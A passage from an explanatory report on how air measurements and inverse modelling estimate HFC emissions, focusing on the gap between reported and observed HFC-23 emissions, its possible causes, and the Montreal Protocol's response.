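| Monday | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The only emissions that fit both days' readings are 3,000 tonnes from A and 5,000 tonnes from B. On Monday, for example, 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.7. The method works because the wind changed. If the air had crossed A and B in the same proportions on both days, the readings would not have been enough to separate their emissions.

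A real inversion has thousands of readings and hundreds of areas, all with errors, so no map fits exactly. Many programs look for the map that makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible. In a simplified form, these are:

- for every reading, (recorded peak − predicted peak)² ÷ (expected error)²
- for every area, (estimated emissions − starting estimate)² ÷ (uncertainty of the starting estimate)²

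The readings largely determine the estimate for an area when the station receives plenty of air from it. When little air arrives from the area, the estimate stays close to the starting figure, whatever the true emissions are.

### Why Gosan covers only part of China

Gosan station is on the south-western tip of Jeju, a South Korean island with little local pollution. It is about 500 km from Shanghai, and the wind often brings it air from China's industrial east coast. Its measurements had already helped trace unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, to the same region.

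Pollution from farther away is harder to use because it spreads out, mixes with gas from other places and reaches Jeju less often. Guangzhou is about 1,700 km away and Chengdu more than 2,000 km. Adam and colleagues therefore limit "eastern China" to nine provinces and cities: Anhui, Beijing, Hebei, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong, Shanghai, Tianjin and Zhejiang. Their figure leaves out any factory in the rest of the country, so China's total should be at least as high.

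For HFC-23, the researchers started from an estimate of 3.2 thousand tonnes a year for this region and ended with 5.6 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes for 2023. The starting estimate still mattered, since the measurements typically reduced its uncertainty by only 30–40%. To see how much their choices affected the result, they ran the inversion 36 times, with three starting maps, three scalings of the starting emissions and four assumptions about the uncertainty of those emissions. The published figure is the average of the 36 results, and the ± is their spread.

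The weather model is another source of error, because a small mistake in the modelled wind can place the source of a peak in the wrong province. Adam and colleagues allowed for a model error equal to 8% of the background concentration, or about 3 parts per trillion in 2023. That is large for a single reading, so the result depends on patterns across many readings. They also estimated emissions over two-year periods to avoid false jumps, which makes sudden changes harder to date.

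Running the same measurements through different models is a stronger test, because it varies more than the settings of one program. *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models* (De Longueville, Melo and colleagues, 2026) did this for north-western Europe, with two weather models and three inversion programs. But models can share a weakness. All three programs assume emissions are constant within each year, and two of them discard readings from most lowland stations when the lowest layer of air is very shallow, because models handle those conditions poorly.

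### Who runs the stations

Two networks provide most of the global measurements of these gases. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) is a partnership of universities and research institutes that measure air continuously at their stations. These include Gosan and the five stations whose measurements are used for the global HFC-23 estimates. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the other network, which relies heavily on flasks that local staff fill with air and send to a laboratory. The two networks often compare their results and supply calibration standards to other groups.

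AGAGE and NOAA's network both depend heavily on American public money. NOAA is a federal agency, and NASA has long been AGAGE's main funder, although other governments and research agencies support particular stations. PARIS, an EU-funded research project, has added data from stations in Germany, Italy, Hungary and Norway since 2023. Some of these measurements are not part of a long-term programme, so they could stop when the project's funding ends.

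Large areas are still too far from any suitable station. According to Montzka and colleagues, all regional estimates of HFC-23 emissions for 2023 add up to only 43 ± 10% of the global total. They found no estimates from air measurements since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, all of which reported generating HFC-23 in 2023. Sun, Yao and colleagues also could not trace 46% of the world's 2020 emissions of another gas, HCFC-22, to particular countries (*Emissions of HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b in China during 2018–2021*).

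### The effort to add stations

An advisory committee under the Vienna Convention has identified ten locations where air measurements would fill major gaps. It gave priority to five regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central or southern South America. Possible locations for the other five are Algeria, Ecuador, Mexico, Nigeria and Russia.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) explains that the committee wants a low-cost start. Before choosing a site, scientists simulate which emissions a station there could detect. A station covers emissions from within roughly 500 to 1,000 km, but this range changes with the seasons. Local staff then fill flasks twice a week for about six months. If the site and the team prove suitable, the staff take samples more often and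 may eventually install a continuous instrument. Electricity, internet access and security all matter, and so do customs rules, because the flasks have to cross borders.

In November 2025 the parties let the Secretariat spend up to $100,000 on monitoring in 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The Multilateral Fund's governing committee agreed in June 2026 to pay for pilot projects. Refindustry, a trade news site, reported $9.25 million for three pilots and $1.8 million for continuous stations.

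By July 2026, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the Secretariat that they were interested in continuing to discuss a station. A co-chair of the advisory committee had also consulted India and Saudi Arabia, but neither had sent a similar notice.

At MOP 38 in November, the parties discussed governance, funding, data sharing and liability for new stations. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they adopted no decision on monitoring because they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. The disagreement does not cancel the pilot funding, but a government may hesitate to host a station without such rules, since the readings could contradict its own reports or those of its neighbours.

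### HFCs in ordinary use

The same methods work for the HFCs in air conditioners, refrigerators and foam, but the results are harder to compare with official figures because the Protocol's reports on these gases cover only supply. Developed countries report their HFC emissions under the UNFCCC, but developing countries do not have to.

North-western Europe has both emissions reports and a dense network of stations. De Longueville and colleagues used measurements from 11 stations to estimate emissions of 11 HFCs from Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The total fell from 40 ± 3 million tonnes CO2e in 2016 to 29 ± 2 million in 2023. Emissions of HFC-134a, HFC-125 and HFC-143a fell, while HFC-32 emissions rose as manufacturers adopted it as a replacement.

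These estimates generally agreed with what governments had reported, which is good evidence that the inventories and the inversions both work reasonably well there. They differed mainly on HFC-134a and HFC-125 in France and Germany in the earlier years. Such differences can help a country improve its inventory. De Longueville and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found a mismatch in British emissions of HFC-134a and showed how air measurements could help refine the reported figure.

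Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated that China's emissions of HFC-125, HFC-134a and HFC-143a rose from 7.1 million tonnes CO2e in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to IIR's *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. They used measurements from a station at Changdao in northern China, close to much of the country's fluorochemical industry. Refindustry's *Sustained Increases in Hydrofluorocarbon Emissions from China and Implications for Global Emissions* names Shandong, Henan and Hebei as the largest sources in the north. The national total is probably less certain than the estimates for those provinces, because they are much nearer the station than most of the country is.

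Measurements from southern China also show strong growth. *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in Southern China* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first frequent HFC measurements there, made in 2022–2023. It found that emissions from the Yangtze River Delta, the area around Shanghai, were higher than in 2012–2016 by 94% for HFC-134a, 188% for HFC-32 and 201% for HFC-125. The HFC-134a increase has an uncertainty of 55 percentage points, so it is much clearer that emissions rose than by how much.

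None of this growth put China in breach of the Amendment, since its freeze began only in 2024.

Observed emissions can also be lower than inventory estimates. *Emissions of HFC-134a in China and Reconciliation of Discrepancies* (2025) put China's emissions of that gas at 33.1 ± 7.5 thousand tonnes in 2020, compared with about 58 thousand implied by an earlier inventory. Between 2015 and 2020, the observed figure rose by 2% and the inventory figure by 48%. The study attributed 36% of the 2020 difference to the inventory's consumption data and 64% to its emission functions, which are assumptions about how much of the gas escapes from a product each year.

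### Why emissions lag behind consumption

Those assumptions matter because of the bank, the HFCs already inside equipment and foam. Suppose a country with no HFCs starts buying 10,000 tonnes a year, all for air conditioners. Each year, 10% of the gas in its air conditioners leaks, including gas added that year. After ten years, the country halves its purchases.

| Year | Consumption (tonnes) | Emissions (tonnes) | Bank at end of year (tonnes) |
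|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,095 | 36,856 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,513 | 58,619 |
| 11 | 5,000 | 6,362 | 57,257 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 5,893 | 53,042 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5,528 | 49,749 |

For the first ten years, emissions rise although consumption is constant. When consumption falls by half in year 11, emissions fall by only 2%. After that the country emits more than it buys, and in year 20 its emissions are only 15% below the peak. All of its consumption reports could still be accurate.

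An inventory can therefore be wrong even if the trade data are right. If the machines leaked only 5% a year, emissions in year 10 would be about 4,000 tonnes. An analyst who assumed 10% would expect 6,500 tonnes, far more than the air measurements showed, even though nobody had hidden anything. Real inventories are more complicated, because a car air conditioner, a supermarket freezer and a sheet of foam all lose gas at different rates, and much of the gas may escape only when someone scraps the product.

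European data are consistent with this lag. By 2024 the EU's consumption was 72% below its baseline, while observed emissions in north-western Europe fell by just over a quarter between 2016 and 2023. The two figures cover different countries and starting points, but emissions fell less than consumption, as one would expect from the lag. Worldwide emissions could keep rising after the 2023 peak in consumption for as long as the bank keeps growing.

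In 2022, China emitted 206 million tonnes CO2e of the three HFCs that Hu and colleagues studied. In 2023, it consumed 769 million tonnes CO2e of all HFCs. Part of the difference is HFC-32 and other gases outside the study. Much of the rest went into equipment, some of it for export, and will leak later.

The bank, meaning gas held in equipment for years, is a much weaker explanation for a mismatch in HFC-23, because by-product gas that a factory fails to capture escapes at once.

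## HFC-23: reported and observed emissions compared

Governments reported HFC-23 emissions of about 1,000 tonnes for 2024, but air measurements show the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes. Other known sources could account for up to 2,500 tonnes of the difference, which leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained. The gap opened in 2015 and is far too large to be a measurement error. Regional measurements place about 40% of the gap in eastern China, and more than half has no known location.

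### How HFC-23 forms and how plants destroy it

Factories make HCFC-22 from chloroform and hydrogen fluoride. Each reaction replaces one chlorine atom with a fluorine atom:

1. CHCl3 + HF → CHCl2F + HCl (chloroform becomes HCFC-21)
2. CHCl2F + HF → CHClF2 + HCl (HCFC-21 becomes HCFC-22, the intended product)
3. CHClF2 + HF → CHF3 + HCl (some of the HCFC-22 becomes HFC-23)

Operators try to remove the HCFC-22 before the third reaction happens, but some always reacts further. Plants typically generate 10–30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22 (1–3%), though the rate can reach 4%, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Good design lowers the rate, but an operator may accept a higher one to make HCFC-22 faster.

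HFC-23 boils at −82°C, well below the boiling point of HCFC-22, so a plant can separate the two by distillation and send the HFC-23 to an incinerator. Indian producers burn it at 1,100°C for at least two seconds. The heat breaks the molecules apart, leaving mainly carbon dioxide and hydrogen fluoride, and the plant then removes the hydrogen fluoride from the exhaust.

Incinerators that Chinese plants installed in the 2000s through a UN programme destroyed 99% or more of their HFC-23, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. A plant in Dordrecht, the Netherlands, reports destroying more than 99.99%. But until it installed extra equipment at the end of 2023, some HFC-23 escaped whenever the incinerator failed or the plant started up or shut down.

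### Adding up emissions from factory data

The basic bottom-up calculation multiplies three numbers:

emissions = HCFC-22 output × by-product rate × share not destroyed

Suppose a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a by-product rate of 2%. It generates 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23. If it releases the gas whenever its incinerator is off, its emissions are:

| Incinerator | Share not destroyed | HFC-23 emissions (tonnes) |
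|---|---|---|
| Runs all year and destroys 99% | 1% | 10 |
| Destroys 99% but is off for 10% of the year | 10.9% | 109 |
| Off all year | 100% | 1,000 |

Running for about five weeks without the incinerator would raise this plant's emissions elevenfold. An estimate based only on the incinerator's rated efficiency would miss nearly all of the increase.

For 2023, governments reported 1.175 million tonnes of HCFC-22 production, 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 generated and 959 tonnes emitted. That implies an average by-product rate of 2.07%, with 3.93% of the gas not destroyed or otherwise captured:

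1,175,000 × 2.07% × 3.93% ≈ 960 tonnes

To produce the observed total of about 14,200 tonnes from these plants alone, the share released would have to be 58%.

China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes that governments declared for 2024. The United States reported 57 tonnes, and the other eight reporting parties declared less than 9 tonnes between them.

Since March 2026, Chinese plants have had to follow a technical specification that gives two ways to calculate how much HFC-23 they generate. In one, staff sample the gas from the reaction unit every day, measure the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 and multiply it by HCFC-22 output. In the other, they take the amount of chloroform used, subtract what was lost or became HCFC-22 or HCFC-21, and count 0.59 tonnes of HFC-23 for each tonne that remains. The plant then subtracts the HFC-23 it destroyed, sold, stored or converted into other chemicals, and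 reports the rest as emissions.

Reported emissions are the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change the result greatly. China generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023 and reported emitting 902, so its plants must have accounted for about 18,300 tonnes. If they had overstated that amount by 5%, true emissions would have been about twice the reported figure. The environment ministry has sent technical and financial experts to check every HCFC-22 producer each year since 2021, but before the specification the experts could choose a different estimation method for each plant.

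India has reported zero HFC-23 emissions every year since 2021. The formula it submitted adds the gas sent for incineration to the change in stocks, which gives the amount captured, not the amount that escaped. A plant can also report zero in good faith while still emitting HFC-23. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the example of an operator that tests its main vent four times a year, always when the HFC-23 is going to the incinerator, and never checks its acid tanks or waste water.

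The panel estimates that sources outside these reports emit 500–2,500 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. The two largest and least certain sources are plants that turn HCFC-22 into ingredients for fluoropolymers such as Teflon (100–1,000 tonnes) and HFC-23 that leaves HCFC-22 plants in products and waste, especially hydrochloric acid (10–1,000 tonnes). Fire protection, very cold refrigeration and electronics factories add about 100 tonnes each.

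### The expected fall and the record high

Observed and reported emissions used to agree. From 2006, developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 through the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. Observed emissions fell from 13.3 thousand tonnes that year to 9.6 thousand in 2009, consistent with reports of HFC-23 destruction. As the credits ended, emissions rose again, reaching 14.5 thousand tonnes in 2014.

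China and India then started programmes of their own. China reported eliminating 45% of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In October 2016, India ordered its producers to incinerate the gas. Stanley and colleagues estimated the effect these measures should have had by multiplying developing countries' HCFC-22 output by typical emission rates, subtracting the reported destruction and adding developed countries' own emission figures. They calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2.4 thousand tonnes.

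Air measurements showed that HFC-23 emissions in 2017 were 12.5 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes higher than expected. In 2018, emissions reached 15.9 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes, the highest level on record at the time.

The inventory's figure for its starting year, 2014, was 20.8 thousand tonnes, far more than the station measurements implied, because its compilers assumed that plants stopped destroying HFC-23 when the credits ended. Stanley and colleagues concluded that some incinerators had kept running. The main finding changes little, since a fall from the observed 2014 level to 2.4 thousand tonnes would still have been 83%.

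Over 2015–2017, observed HFC-23 emissions exceeded expected emissions by 24.4 thousand tonnes. Using a GWP of 12,690, Stanley and colleagues put this at 309 million tonnes CO2e, about as much as Spain emitted in 2017. With the treaty's value of 14,800, the figure would be about 361 million tonnes. They thought that either the reported cuts had not fully happened or factories were making unreported HCFC-22.

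Adam and colleagues extended the record to 2023. Emissions fell from a peak of 17.3 thousand tonnes in 2019 to 14.0 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes in 2023, which was still five times the emissions reported for 2021.

That multiple depends on which reports one uses. The Protocol's reports cover only factories that make HCFCs and HFCs. They total 1,300 tonnes for 2021, when some governments did not yet have to report. Inventories under the UNFCCC cover more sources and sometimes do not account for destruction. Russia and the United States together listed about 1,000 tonnes in those inventories for 2022, but 43.5 tonnes in their 2023 reports to the Ozone Secretariat.

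### The assessment panels' estimates

Two of the Protocol's expert panels have studied the gap between reported and observed emissions. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) estimates emissions from air measurements, and TEAP adds up the known sources. In 2024, SAP found that observed 2022 emissions were 10.5–12.5 thousand tonnes higher than reports could explain. A year later, Montzka and colleagues put the 2023 gap at 11.4–12.8 thousand tonnes, using both the Protocol's reports and developed countries' UNFCCC inventories.

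They also calculated how much would remain after counting every known source, reported or not. Observed emissions were 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes, and TEAP's estimate for known sources was then 1.6–3.7 thousand. Up to about 0.2 thousand tonnes could also form in the air as other fluorinated gases break down. The two ends of the range are:

- Smallest gap: 13.5 − 3.7 − 0.2 = 9.6 thousand tonnes
- Largest gap: 14.9 − 1.6 = 13.3 thousand tonnes

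At the treaty's GWP, the gap between reported and observed emissions is 142–197 million tonnes CO2e a year. For comparison, the United States consumed 172 million tonnes CO2e of all HFCs in 2024. The gap was larger in 2019, at 15,000 tonnes, or 222 million tonnes CO2e, according to NRDC.

According to SAP's newest figures, included in TEAP's September 2026 report, observed emissions were 14 ± 1 thousand tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, so the fall that began after 2019 has stopped. Known sources now add up to 1.5–3.5 thousand tonnes. TEAP puts the unexplained difference at around 10 thousand tonnes, or 148 million tonnes CO2e, and has found no new industry or process since 2015 that could account for it.

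The new measurements come from the 2026 ozone assessment. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that the panels presented their update at the 38th Meeting of the Parties in November, where the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further analysis.

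### How much comes from eastern China

The clearest regional mismatch is in eastern China. The table compares Adam and colleagues' estimates from the Gosan station with the emissions China reported for the whole country.

| Year | Observed, eastern China (tonnes) | Reported, all of China (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,000 ± 700 | 48 |
| 2021 | 4,600 ± 500 | 1,090 |
| 2022 | 4,900 ± 700 | 637 |
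| 2023 | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 |

Part of China emitted at least four times as much HFC-23 as China reported for the whole country. The Amendment took effect in China only in September 2021, so the first row does not show a breach of the duty to destroy HFC-23. In 2022 and 2023 the duty applied all year, and observed emissions were still six to eight times the reported amount.

Eastern China's emissions had been even higher in 2019, at about 8,000 tonnes. Their fall since then accounts for about 80% of the global fall, which suggests that plants there did start destroying more of the gas or generating less of it.

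Montzka and colleagues compared regional estimates with reports for the other places that stations can observe:

| Area | Observed in 2023 (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) | Share of the global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 for all of China | 40 ± 10% |
| South Korea, North Korea and western Japan | 340 | Less than 30 | 1.5–3% |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (in 2022) | 0.7–1.5% |
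| Australia | 25 | 55 | None |

South Korea and north-western Europe also emitted several times what they reported, but the amounts are small. The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes of the global total with no known location. Those 8,100 tonnes include some emissions that governments reported, as well as about 57% of the gap between reported and observed emissions.

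There is no separate estimate of northern China's share of the gap. Researchers have estimated the region's emissions using measurements from Shangdianzi, a station near Beijing, most recently for 2020–2021. They compared rises in HFC-23 levels with rises in carbon monoxide or HCFC-22, whose emissions had already been estimated. If HFC-23 and carbon monoxide always rise in the same ratio, for example, their emissions should be in that ratio too. But the two gases may come from sources in different places, and any error in the carbon monoxide estimate also affects the HFC-23 estimate.

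Montzka and colleagues warn against adding these results to the Gosan figures. The areas probably overlap, since Adam and colleagues' definition of eastern China includes Beijing and Hebei. Adding the figures could count the same factory's emissions twice.

### Why the global total cannot identify a country

HFC-23 spreads around the world long before it breaks down, so a tonne from a factory in Shandong raises the global average concentration as much as a tonne from one in Gujarat. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres suggests that most emissions come from the north, but this does little to narrow down the source because nearly all HCFC-22 plants are there.

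China generates 79% of the HFC-23 that governments report, but that is not enough to attribute the unlocated emissions to China as well. Doing so would assume that every country destroys the same share of its gas, and the measurements are mainly meant to test how much each country destroys.

Reported generation limits how much of the unlocated emissions some sources could explain. The five HFC-23-generating countries without recent regional estimates, which include India and the United States, accounted for about 7% of reported generation in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. Even if their plants had released all of it, more than 6,000 of the 8,100 unlocated tonnes would remain unexplained. Other known sources, including HFC-23 that forms in the atmosphere, could explain up to about 2,900 tonnes of that remainder.

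The remainder could plausibly come from the parts of China that the Gosan estimate leaves out. Montzka and colleagues note that nobody knows what fraction of the country's HFC-23 emissions the station detects. But this calculation relies on governments' figures for how much HFC-23 their plants generate. If a plant made HCFC-22 without reporting it, or if an unknown process also produces HFC-23, the source could be in any country without a suitable station nearby.

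### Could the gap be a measurement error?

The 2023 gap between observed and reported emissions is about 17 times the stated uncertainty of the observed total. Even the smallest estimate after counting all known sources, 9.6 thousand tonnes, already allows for that uncertainty. An error big enough to close the gap would have to be somewhere in the calculation, but none of its inputs leaves enough room:

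- **Atmospheric lifetime:** if HFC-23 never broke down at all, the growth in its concentration in 2023 would still require emissions of about 12.0 thousand tonnes.
- **Growth:** known sources could supply at most 3.9 thousand tonnes, enough for growth of about 0.15 parts per trillion a year. The stations measured 0.97 ± 0.04, and the satellite record broadly supports them.
- **Calibration:** the reference gases would have to make the readings about 3.6 times too high. The stated uncertainty in the average concentration is only about 2.4%.

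The long agreement between reported and observed emissions is further evidence that a faulty method did not cause the later gap. Between 1995 and 2014, observed emissions differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes. The gap then grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 thousand tonnes within five years. A faulty method should have produced a large gap in the earlier years too.

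TEAP's estimates are less certain than the measurements because they rely on sparse data and expert judgement. But to close the gap, sources outside the Protocol's reports would have to emit about 13,000 tonnes a year, five times TEAP's highest estimate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates at the parties' November 2025 meeting also said the gap was larger than the uncertainties both panels acknowledged.

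The figure for eastern China is less certain than the global total, but it still exceeds China's reported emissions by 4,700 ± 700 tonnes, a gap nearly seven times the stated uncertainty. A separate study, based on measurements from Guangzhou, in southern China, estimated eastern China's emissions at 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year in 2021–2022. Even the lower end of that range is more than three times what China reported for the whole country in either year.

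## Why the HFC-23 gap persists and how the parties have responded

No one has established why the world emits about 10,000 tonnes more HFC-23 each year than known sources account for. The most likely reason is that factories destroy less of the gas than governments report. The evidence for this is indirect, because air measurements cannot show what happens inside a plant. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted a decision on HFC-23 every year since 2022, mostly to ask experts for more analysis and governments for voluntary information.

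### What each explanation would require

Montzka and colleagues see two broad possibilities: plants destroyed less HFC-23 than governments reported, or emissions rose after 2014 from a source that experts have missed or underestimated. The table divides these into five specific explanations and gives a rough calculation, from 2023 and 2024 data, of what would have to be true for each one alone to account for 10,000 tonnes a year.

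| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Incinerators stand idle, or plants bypass them | Over 40% of the HFC-23 that plants report destroying or otherwise capturing escapes |
| Factories make HCFC-22 without reporting it | They make about 480,000 tonnes a year and destroy none of the HFC-23 |
| Plants generate more HFC-23 than they report | The average by-product rate is 2.9% instead of 2.1%, and all the extra gas escapes |
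| Fluoropolymer production emits more than experts think | It releases over 10 kg of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 used, instead of about 1 kg |
| Newer refrigerants turn into HFC-23 in the air | They produce more than 45 times the current upper estimate |

Several of these could be true at once, in which case each would need to supply less.

### Idle or bypassed incinerators

The timing fits this explanation well. As the gap opened and grew, the annual amount of HFC-23 that a few developing countries reported destroying or using as feedstock rose by more than 15,000 tonnes, but observed emissions did not fall to match.

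Plants did destroy some of the HFC-23. Between 2015 and 2019, developing countries reported destroying an average of about 4,000 tonnes a year more than the gap, which Montzka and colleagues take as evidence that some of the reported destruction was real. From 2019 to 2023, HCFC-22 production grew by 15% while HFC-23 emissions fell. But emissions in 2023 still equalled about 1.1% of HCFC-22 production, compared with the 0.1–0.3% that governments' reports imply.

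Operators have a reason to leave an incinerator off, because it costs money to run and earns nothing without carbon credits. But incinerators also stop for ordinary reasons. The Argentine producer FIASA shut its incinerator down for holidays, power cuts, maintenance and sampling, according to TEAP. A plant can avoid emissions during these shutdowns by storing the HFC-23 or halting production.

Reported emissions differ greatly between countries' plants. In 2024 the average was 41 tonnes per facility in China, 5.7 in the United States, 0.4 in the European Union and 0.01 in Japan, while Argentina and South Korea reported zero. Larger plants, equipment faults and different incinerators could all contribute. So could measurement methods, since an operator may record any reading below the detection limit as zero. TEAP could not fully explain the variation from the information governments had supplied.

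### Unreported production and low by-product rates

Factories could also be making HCFC-22 that governments do not know about or do not report. At the average by-product rate, this unreported production would have to equal about 40% of the reported world total to account for the gap.

If firms sold a hidden 480,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year as refrigerant, most of it would eventually leak. That would be hard to reconcile for long with measured emissions, which total only about 300,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The hidden production would be easier to miss if other factories used it up as feedstock. At TEAP's usual assumption that 3.6% of feedstock escapes, it would add only about 17,000 tonnes a year to HCFC-22 emissions.

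However, the Protocol does not limit feedstock production, so firms have less reason to hide it. A firm might still hide production to avoid destroying its HFC-23. TEAP has questioned whether governments' reports include every source of HFC-23, but it has not identified any hidden plants.

An underestimated by-product rate could also explain the gap, and it would require a less extreme error, because an average of 2.9% would still be within the usual range of 1–3%. Until 2026, some Chinese producers did not take daily samples, because the gas at the sampling point contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid. Government experts instead used those plants' chloroform consumption to estimate how much HFC-23 they had generated, and adjusted the result based on their own experience.

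Still, a wrong by-product rate cannot cause emissions unless some of the gas escapes. Suppose a plant generates 1,400 tonnes of HFC-23, estimates that it generated 1,000 and correctly measures that it burned 990. It will report emissions of 10 tonnes, but the true figure is 410 because the 400 tonnes it never counted also went into the air. A wrong by-product rate can therefore hide incomplete destruction, even from an honest operator.

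### Other chemical processes

Besides finding no new industry or process that could explain the gap, TEAP saw no growth in existing uses large enough to do so.

Fluoropolymers are the most plausible candidate because making them uses so much HCFC-22. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls producing materials such as Teflon a massive contributor to greenhouse gas emissions. But most of the HFC-23 in that supply chain forms when factories make the HCFC-22, and governments should already count it. Later, heating HCFC-22 to make the polymer's ingredients typically generates only about 1 kg of HFC-23 per tonne. Production of HCFC-22 for feedstock has also grown for years, which does not match a gap that appeared suddenly and then shrank after 2019.

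Hydrochloric acid is another possible source. HCFC-22 plants make large amounts of it and sell some to other industries, so any HFC-23 dissolved in it may escape far from the plant, for example when a customer uses the acid to clean metal. TEAP calculated that if the acid contained 0.02% HFC-23, it would release about 700 tonnes a year worldwide. To release 10,000 tonnes, the acid would need to contain about 0.29%, which is seven times the highest level that TEAP cites.

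Semiconductor factories use HFC-23 to etch chips and also create some of it from other gases. About 490 tonnes a year leave their etching chambers, and TEAP estimates that 83% of this passes through equipment that destroys 98% of it. The calculation is:

490 × (1 − 0.83 × 0.98) ≈ 90 tonnes

Even if none of that equipment worked, the chip industry would emit less than 5% of the missing amount.

These smaller sources, which the plant reports do not cover, seem to explain most of South Korea's apparent discrepancy. The country reported no HFC-23 emissions from its HCFC-22 plant in 2023, but air measurements put its total at 230 ± 20 tonnes. Its inventory for 2022 lists about 184 tonnes from fire protection, refrigeration and electronics. Such sources are unlikely to explain most of the discrepancy in eastern China, where observed emissions are more than 20 times larger.

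### Breakdown of newer refrigerants

Some fluorinated gases, including HFC-143a and the newer refrigerant HFO-1234ze(E), break down in the air into trifluoroacetaldehyde. Sunlight then splits this compound, and a small fraction of it becomes HFC-23.

In 2024 the SAP estimated that reactions in the air produced less than 430 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. Two laboratory teams then used different methods to measure how often HFC-23 forms when sunlight splits the molecules it comes from. Both found that only 0.17% of the split molecules form HFC-23 at a wavelength typical of the lower atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues used these results to halve the upper limit to 215 tonnes a year.

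The true amount is probably lower, because they used the highest published estimate of how fast sunlight breaks up trifluoroacetaldehyde and left out other reactions that may remove it without forming HFC-23. Of the five explanations, this is the easiest to rule out as a major cause.

### The carbon credits that paid for destruction

Buyers in richer countries could count carbon credits from the Clean Development Mechanism towards their own emission targets. Destroying HFC-23 was especially profitable because each tonne destroyed earned credits for thousands of tonnes of CO2. In 2010 and 2011, projects destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, about three-quarters of it in China.

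Critics feared that the credits rewarded factories for making more HFC-23. If a plant producing 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year let its by-product rate rise from 2% to 3%, it would generate another 500 tonnes of HFC-23. At the treaty's GWP of 14,800, destroying the extra gas would cut emissions by 7.4 million tonnes CO2e, worth $37 million if credits sold for $5 each. The operator could earn more by making extra waste than by running the plant efficiently.

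The end of the credits reversed this incentive, because destruction then only cost money. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP noted at the parties' meeting in November 2025 that the market for HFC-23 credits had ended in 2015, the year the gap appeared, but stressed that any link between the two would be speculative.

That caution is justified. Emissions were already rising before 2015, but they still roughly matched what scientists expected from the reports. The loss of credits could explain why plants destroyed less HFC-23, but not why governments then reported that destruction had increased.

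A change in verification may partly explain the gap. Under the credit system, outsiders had to verify that HFC-23 had been destroyed before a project could sell its credits. The later figures came from national programmes, in which nobody was buying the avoided emissions. Reports matched air measurements under the credit system but diverged from them under the national programmes, although this alone does not show that weaker checks caused the gap.

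### Whether plants can destroy nearly all of it

Technology does not seem to be the obstacle. Indian producers report a combustion efficiency of 99.999% for their incinerators. The operator of the Dutch plant at Dordrecht says that its newer equipment has stopped emissions of concentrated HFC-23, even when the main incinerator fails. The company measures its waste streams continuously, and the authorities inspect the site and audit the company's reports.

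Those are companies' own accounts, but Rust and colleagues measured the Dutch factory's emissions from outside in a study published in 2024. They released a known amount of a tracer gas at the site and measured it downwind together with HFC-23. Because the two gases travel in the same air, the ratio between them gives the factory's emissions without its records. If the tracer escaped at 1 kg an hour and the air downwind contained half as much HFC-23 by weight, the factory would be emitting 0.5 kg an hour. The experiment supported the view that existing equipment can prevent most HFC-23 emissions.

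Inspectors could use the same method at other plants, provided they could get close enough to release the tracer and take measurements.

### China's rules

China has added controls on HFC-23 since it joined the Amendment. In September 2021 the environment ministry told producers to destroy the gas with approved technology and keep records of how much they generated, destroyed, stored and sold. Producers also had to prevent direct releases when an incinerator stopped. The ministry began its yearly plant checks that year.

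In February 2026 the ministry trained more than 120 people in Shandong to use its new standard for calculating emissions. They included local environmental officials and staff from every company that generates HFC-23. During the training, participants visited a producer's sampling point, incinerator and laboratory.

The air measurements show no clear effect from the 2021 rules. Emissions from eastern China fell sharply in 2020, before the ministry issued the rules, and were no lower in 2023 than in 2021. The 2026 standard is too new to judge from air measurements. It should make plants' figures more consistent, but inspectors will still depend on samples and meter readings that the companies take.

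### Why a breach is difficult to prove

Inside Climate News reported that the emissions from eastern China suggest the country may be violating the Amendment. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* also describes the gap as a compliance concern. Turning that concern into a formal finding would be difficult.

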